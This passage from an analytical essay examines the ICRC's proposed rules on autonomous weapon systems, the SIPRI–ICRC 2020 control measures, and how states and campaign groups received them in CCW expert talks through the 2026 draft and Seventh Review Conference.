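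Such a ban would go beyond existing law, which allows attacks on enemy combatants and does not generally require a weapon to recognise surrender (an artillery shell cannot). Critics can object to the ban on this ground, and the ICRC largely accepts the point. It argues that using AWS against people would carry a significant risk of violations in realistic combat, not that every use would be unlawful. In a later paper, it points out that states have often restricted weapons that the general rules did not absolutely forbid, and have often protected people more strictly than objects. They banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. States make treaties to change the law, so going beyond existing law is no reason to reject the proposal.

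The distinction between people and objects is harder to justify. An AWS that recognises a tank may kill the crew inside, and they too die because sensor data matched a profile. The ICRC concedes that its ethical concerns extend to any AWS that endangers people, but considers them most acute when people are the direct target. Its legal argument supports the distinction better. A tank usually remains a lawful target whatever its crew intends, whereas a soldier on foot is protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

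### What counts as unpredictable

Boulanin and colleagues treated unpredictability as a matter of degree, something that tighter limits and better training could reduce or offset. They mentioned excluding machine learning only as one option. But they also wrote that an autonomous weapon system must be "understandable, predictable and explainable" to pass safety and legal reviews. The ICRC uses the same three ideas in its test, though it does not credit the report for them.

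The ICRC proposed a ban because users who cannot predict what will trigger a strike cannot limit its effects or explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Both problems arise if the software is opaque, or if it keeps learning during an attack and changes what it will fire at.

The test's weak point is the word "sufficiently". The ICRC accepts that every AWS is unpredictable to some degree, so the ban depends on where states set the threshold. In March 2019 it asked states what minimum level of predictability they would tolerate, but it did not specify one in its 2021 position.

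The later paper makes the test easier to apply by separating design from use. If the design prevents anyone from foreseeing the effects, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and states should ban it. A more predictable weapon may still be unlawful in a particular attack. For example, a commander would break the rule against indiscriminate attacks by activating an AWS against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. The ICRC also says users must understand the sensors, the target profile and the potential effects, including the risk of error, malfunction or enemy deception.

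The ICRC says that weapons whose targeting changes after activation are likely to be indiscriminate, which is convincing, because nobody could have tested the altered version. But its summary of the proposed rules names weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely examples, without limiting this to weapons that change after activation. The argument does not apply to a system whose software engineers train, freeze and test before launch. The ICRC also objects that the behaviour of complex swarms can only be estimated as probabilities. This cannot be enough to condemn a weapon, because the accuracy of artillery is also a probability. It matters more whether the test results still hold where the weapon is used, since an enemy there will be trying to deceive its sensors.

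### Whether AWS could do better than people

Supporters of AWS argue that such weapons could be more precise than others and comply with IHL better than people do. The ICRC replies that the comparison should be between people attacking targets they have chosen and people using AWS against targets they have not specifically chosen. Soldiers already find it hard to foresee and limit the effects of their attacks, and the ICRC thinks AWS can only make this harder. It also says that limits on AWS would not prevent armed forces from using new technology to improve precision. For example, a person can choose the target and let software guide the missile to it.

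The ICRC makes the right comparison but does not prove that AWS always make compliance harder, since that depends on the alternative. An artillery barrage against a column of tanks could harm more civilians than munitions whose sensors respond only to tanks, and the ICRC offers no casualty data to settle such cases. In a later paper, the ICRC says the duty of precaution may require an attacker to choose a non-autonomous weapon if that would reduce civilian harm. The same duty could sometimes favour an AWS. If civilians were near the tanks, the ICRC's strictest limits would rule out the sensor-equipped munitions, which is a drawback of firm rules.

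### The ICRC's 2025 position paper

The ICRC has kept both prohibitions and all four kinds of limit, but it has tightened some of them. In 2021 it suggested, as an example, that states might restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. It now asks for a rule that AWS may attack nothing else. Under that rule, armed forces could still attack a civilian truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, or a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, but not with an AWS. The ICRC had grouped the number of strikes with duration and area, but now treats it as a separate limit.

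The paper also addresses what counts as a single attack, a question the 2020 report left open. The ICRC agrees with Boulanin and colleagues that an attack begins at activation, and it cites their 2021 study on the comparison with laying mines. But it treats each time the AWS selects and engages a target as a separate attack. Before activation, a commander must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. If states accepted this reading, it would largely address Moyes's concern that one broad judgement could replace many specific ones. The ICRC does allow a commander to consider some strikes together when weighing military advantage, for instance if several strikes on radars are part of one operation against an air-defence system.

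The ICRC has become more flexible on supervision. It now asks for the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. This brings back the fail-safe mechanisms of the 2020 report and something like its exception for unsupervised weapons. The ICRC does not let users rely on such a mechanism alone, and it says that choosing an AWS cannot excuse a failure to take feasible precautions. If an AWS fires too fast for anyone to intervene and a slower weapon would allow a person to prevent civilian harm, the user may have to choose the slower one. The ICRC has not softened its position on targets. In a working paper of August 2026, it again asked for the ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature.

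## What states and campaign groups accepted and disputed

States began to put their ideas about human control in writing almost a year before the ICRC issued its recommendations. The pandemic had disrupted the GGE's plan to meet in June and August 2020, so its chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to explain in writing how they would apply the 2019 guiding principles. Their replies and the September session that followed are the best early evidence of how states received measures like those in the SIPRI–ICRC report. Many accepted such measures as good practice, but states disagreed about whether any should be compulsory.

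### The 2020 commentaries

The report came out on 2 June 2020, too late for some of the papers to draw on it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, dated its commentary 20 May, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Finland's paper under 1 June. Germany's commentary followed on 24 June, and the United States dated its commentary 1 September.

Brazil cited the report by name in a working paper of 19 August. The paper appears, with an introduction by the diplomat Alessandro Candeas, in the volume of the Rio seminar. Brazil called the SIPRI–ICRC definition of an AWS "elegant in its simplicity" and asked the GGE to adopt it. It also restated the three control measures and suggested that the group work out how to turn them into IHL parameters, roughly as Boulanin and colleagues had hoped states would.

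But Brazil's endorsement was partial. It proposed a longer definition covering "intelligent" weapons that learn, which would leave out the simpler machines that the SIPRI–ICRC wording includes. It also rejected "human judgment" and "intent" as subjective concepts, although the second half of the report's test requires both from the user. Brazil preferred things an outsider can check, such as which mode the weapon is in and whether a person can override it. For example, a supervisor might have to enter a password before a weapon switches from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode. That would leave a record of who made the decision, but it wouldn't show whether they had thought about it.

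Switzerland, one of the report's three funders, lists the report beside its own commentary on the foreign ministry's *Conventional weapons* page. In the commentary, Switzerland proposed adjusting limits on target profiles to the environment in which the weapon operates. This resembles the report's advice to combine measures, but Switzerland, as a funder, may well have held that view already.

Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 reviewed 30 commentaries and working papers in October 2020. At least 14 mentioned limits on time and area, and at least 14 mentioned technical features such as contact with the weapon, recall, supervision or self-destruction. More than ten mentioned predictability or foreseeability. Spain, Sweden and a group of nine states, including Austria, Brazil and Germany, suggested limiting the types of target. These ideas closely match the report's measures, but most had circulated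 in Geneva for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence of the report's influence.

Minor was wary of the technical features and thought states should agree on principles of control before mechanisms. Self-destruction, for instance, is useful because it limits how long a weapon operates, but it is not in itself a form of control. This is a fair warning about any list of measures, including the one in the 2020 report. A munition that destroys itself after ten hours has a fail-safe, but its user may have no idea what it will hit before then.

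### What the September 2020 session agreed

The GGE met from 21 to 25 September 2020, partly in Geneva and partly online. Delegates from 56 of the convention's 125 states parties took part, and Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski returned as chair. Laura Bruun writes in SIPRI's yearbook that states agreed that human control depends heavily on context and extends over the weapon's whole life cycle. They also agreed that it is a means of complying with IHL, not an end in itself.

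If human control is only a means to lawful results, a sufficiently good machine might need less of it, as one of the two schools of thought at the Stockholm workshop believed. Treating control this way leaves little room for the ethical argument that a person should make each decision to kill even if a machine would cause less harm. Several states made that argument anyway. Sri Lanka, for example, said the real issue was whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions at all, however precise it was.

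In his April 2021 summary, Gjorgjinski reported that many delegations believed armed forces cannot comply with IHL unless people keep some form of control, involvement or judgement. Several considered it relevant to limit how long a weapon operates, over what range, and which functions run autonomously. The summary also covers the operator's understanding of the system and its surroundings, the ability to deactivate or override it, and the need to exercise control close in time to the attack. It clearly reflects the SIPRI–ICRC report's controls on parameters and on human–machine interaction. It reflects the report's environmental measure less clearly, because that measure involves keeping civilians out of an area, while the summary refers to the operator's understanding of it.

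*Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 used the term "human control", as did the Arab Group. At least 16 referred to "meaningful human control", and at least 13 objected to using autonomous weapons against people.

Human Rights Watch (2020) told the session that it coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so it was not a neutral observer. It also set a low bar for the 16, counting a state if it referred to "meaningful human control" as a term that it "or others embraced". Most importantly, using the phrase didn't mean that a state wanted a treaty. India, Japan and the Netherlands are among the 16, but according to Bruun all three argued against starting treaty negotiations at that point. France, which also spoke of human control and had proposed six measures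 to secure it, took the same view.

Human Rights Watch concluded that a majority of CCW states agreed on the need for a new treaty. Only 46 states spoke, so this can be true only if statements by groups such as the Non-Aligned Movement count for every member. The case that states were converging on the measures was stronger, because those states included both supporters and opponents of a treaty.

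### The campaigners' version of control

In its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots divided meaningful human control into three components. The decision-making component requires that the operator understand the system and its surroundings and have enough time to deliberate. The technological component covers predictability, reliability, the information given to the operator, and the ability to intervene after activation. The operational component limits how long and where the system can be used, which types of target it can strike, and how much time can pass between a person's legal assessment and the strike.

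Nearly all of this has a counterpart in the 2020 report. The two probably have a common origin, since Article 36 worked with the campaign and Moyes took part in the Stockholm workshop. The campaign cannot have copied the published report, because it wrote its commentary earlier and based it on a paper of November 2019.

The campaign and the report differ more in how they use the list. Boulanin and colleagues let a state balance the measures against one another in each situation. The campaign wanted a treaty to make some of them prerequisites, such as a minimum standard of predictability or a maximum area, under a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It chose the words "use of force" so that the duty would also bind police forces and would not go out of date as weapons changed. It would ban AWS that select people as targets, even if their users kept meaningful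 control. Environmental control is again the weaker part of the campaign's list, which would limit where a weapon may operate but, unlike the report's, does not include warning civilians or fencing them away.

Article 36 proposed much the same structure in October 2020, seven months before the ICRC adopted its position. It wanted to prohibit AWS that target people or that users cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. For these, it asked for control over the "process" (the target profile) and the "context" (the time and space in which the weapon applies that profile). It also suggested considering a cap on how many times a weapon may apply force after activation, which the ICRC later included under the scale of use. Article 36 bases its ban on targeting people on human dignity, whereas the ICRC adds the legal argument that a sensor cannot detect who is protected from attack.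 The legal argument is more likely to persuade a government that does not accept the claim about dignity.

### The American case for judgement

The United States made the most detailed case against a separate duty of control. *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), its statement to the GGE on the first day of the September session, said that IHL "does not establish a requirement for 'human control' as such". On this view, the law requires attackers to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, but does not specify how they should combine people and machines to do so.

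This helps to explain the American preference for "judgement". What matters to the United States is whether a weapon carries out the intent of its commanders and operators, and automation can sometimes do that better than a hand on the controls. At the Rio seminar Karl Chang, a Pentagon lawyer, gave the example of C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming mortar shells and rockets faster and more precisely than a human gunner could. More manual control would make it worse at the job its crew wants done. (The terminology was not quite settled even among allies. Bruun records the United States and Britain as favouring yet another phrase, "human–machine teaming", in September 2020.)

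The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) apply this reasoning to weapons that select targets their user did not know about at activation. A commander could comply with the principle of distinction by using the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, or by directing it at a class of military targets, such as incoming projectiles, that it identifies reliably enough. To assess proportionality, the commander should consider which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it performs, what harm its strikes could do, and how many military targets it may find. That is close to the "reasonable certainty" about effects that Boulanin and colleagues require, although the United States does not call it control.

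The commentary also says users must take feasible precautions, and its examples cover all three of the report's control measures. The table lists these measures alongside the campaign's components.

| Control measure in the 2020 report | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, May 2020 | United States, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of use | Limits on duration, size of area and types of target | Self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |
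| Environment of use | Limits on the kind of area; the operator's understanding of it | Warnings to civilian aircraft and ships |
| Human–machine interaction | Information for the operator, time to deliberate, ability to intervene | Monitoring; clear procedures for switching functions on and off |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about legal status. The United States introduces its examples with "may include", and the underlying duty covers only what is feasible. If an enemy jammed the link to a circling munition, a commander following the American approach could argue that monitoring was no longer feasible and that the attack remained lawful if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. The campaign's treaty might make supervision a condition of use, in which case the munition would have to stop. The 2020 report falls between these positions because it would allow the user to compensate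 for the lost link with tighter parameters.

Among supporters of "control", the campaign has answered the American argument by saying that "judgment" and "intervention" imply a weaker role for people. Brazil's answer is better because it identifies a specific failure, in which a commander judges well and in good faith but the machine does something else. Brazil accepts that both concepts are needed, with judgement guiding the decision to deploy a weapon and control applying to its operation. The United States would reply that it already requires testing, training and clear interfaces to prevent "unintended engagements". However, it also says in its commentary that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is not, as such, a violation of IHL. If so, good intent at activation may be enough to clear the commander, and victims of a malfunction would have to seek redress under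 other rules.

The United States also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. Chang pointed to robots that scout ahead of a patrol, so that soldiers are less likely to have to fire immediately in self-defence, and to software that helps commanders notice civilians. These benefits are real, but neither example requires a weapon that selects its own targets. C-RAM supports his case better because it fires at targets nobody has individually chosen. But those targets are shells and rockets, and few supporters of a treaty want to ban that use.

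Chang pointed out that, in US terms, a missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular tank for it, and autonomous if it circles an area and selects one itself. He asked whether critics were worried about a type of weapon or a way of using weapons. Boulanin and colleagues' measures in the 2020 report are mainly about use, so they remain relevant whichever answer a state gives.

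### Russia's absence and the failure of 2021

Russia's first objection was to the September 2020 session itself. It wanted to postpone all meetings until delegates could gather in person, did not take part, and declared in April 2021 that the session had "no official status". Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela also criticised remote meetings, citing time differences and unequal access to technology. Bruun suggests that some states, Russia in particular, may have used the dispute to stall the talks. The November 2020 session did not take place, and states did not agree on a programme for 2021 until April that year.

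Russia had already argued in 2019 that existing law was sufficient. Because it was absent in 2020, none of the counts of convergence include it. Under the consensus rule, a single state can block a text that 45 others support.

The new chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, held online consultations from 28 June to 2 July 2021. *Informal consultations on autonomous weapons show the imperative of prohibition* (2021) describes them. By then, groups of states had begun to submit joint papers. Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed elements for a framework leading to a treaty, and France and Germany outlined a "normative and operational framework". Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States also filed a paper together. Human Rights Watch found the pro-treaty proposals stronger and more specific than those of the previous September. Reaching Critical Will's archive includes two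 papers that the chair circulated in early August to help the group reach joint recommendations.

Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) quotes the chair acknowledging that "it was not possible for the group to develop and agree" on a report for the Review Conference. The chair's own summary recorded options ranging from a treaty to a political declaration, but no state had to accept any of them. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, states gave the GGE another year to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus, but did not open treaty negotiations.

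States that opposed a treaty still accepted control measures. In its 2023 report, the GGE agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits are controls on the weapon's parameters of use, but "when necessary" leaves each state to decide when they apply. The GGE also agreed that states should train and instruct the weapon's operators.

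### The 2026 text

From 2024 the group had the more ambitious task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, describes the weapons by what they do, which is to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This description is close to the SIPRI–ICRC definition, but it keeps the word "lethal", which several states had wanted to drop. The group agreed the wording only provisionally and without prejudging the nature of the instrument.

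States had long disagreed over whether to use "judgment" or "control", and the drafters used both. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which includes the words Brazil and the United States each preferred. The phrase has the same difficulty that Article 36 had identified with "meaningful" ten years earlier, because somebody still has to determine what is appropriate in a given context.

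The draft report of July 2026 partly answers that. Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control and sets out specific measures for it in subparagraphs (a) to (d). In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC singles out this paragraph, calls the measures "practical operational guidance" and insists that states keep the present level of detail. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues had wanted states to move in this way from a general demand for control to particular measures.

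Other parts of the draft correspond to the first half of the report's two-part test. Paragraph 32 prohibits the use of AWS whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under paragraph 39(c), the weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the draft also calls for testing in realistic and variable conditions. Because the ban in paragraph 32 depends on existing law, a state that believes IHL requires little foresight could read the ban as requiring little too.

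The most important loss in the 2026 draft is a clause from the December 2025 version that restricted AWS to targeting objects that are military by nature. The draft also does not prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed text to add both the restriction and a prohibition to the elements, including a new subparagraph in paragraph 36. Its example of the risk is a bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Limiting the weapon's area or hours of operation would make such a mistake less likely, but only a limit on targets would rule out AWS attacks on buses.

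The ICRC thought the draft seriously incomplete but still considered it a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Being ready to negotiate did not mean that a state was satisfied with every provision.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told the committee preparing the Review Conference (United Nations, 2026, transcript). This was a considerable advance on 2021, when the group could not agree on a report. No state promised to be bound, however, because the group's mandate was to formulate the elements of an instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be.

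States left that question open again at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. They told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", avoiding the word "negotiate", which Russia had blocked. The instrument could be a protocol, which would make measures such as those in paragraph 36 legal duties for the states that join it. It could also be a political declaration, in which case a commander who ignored those measures would break a political commitment but not the law.
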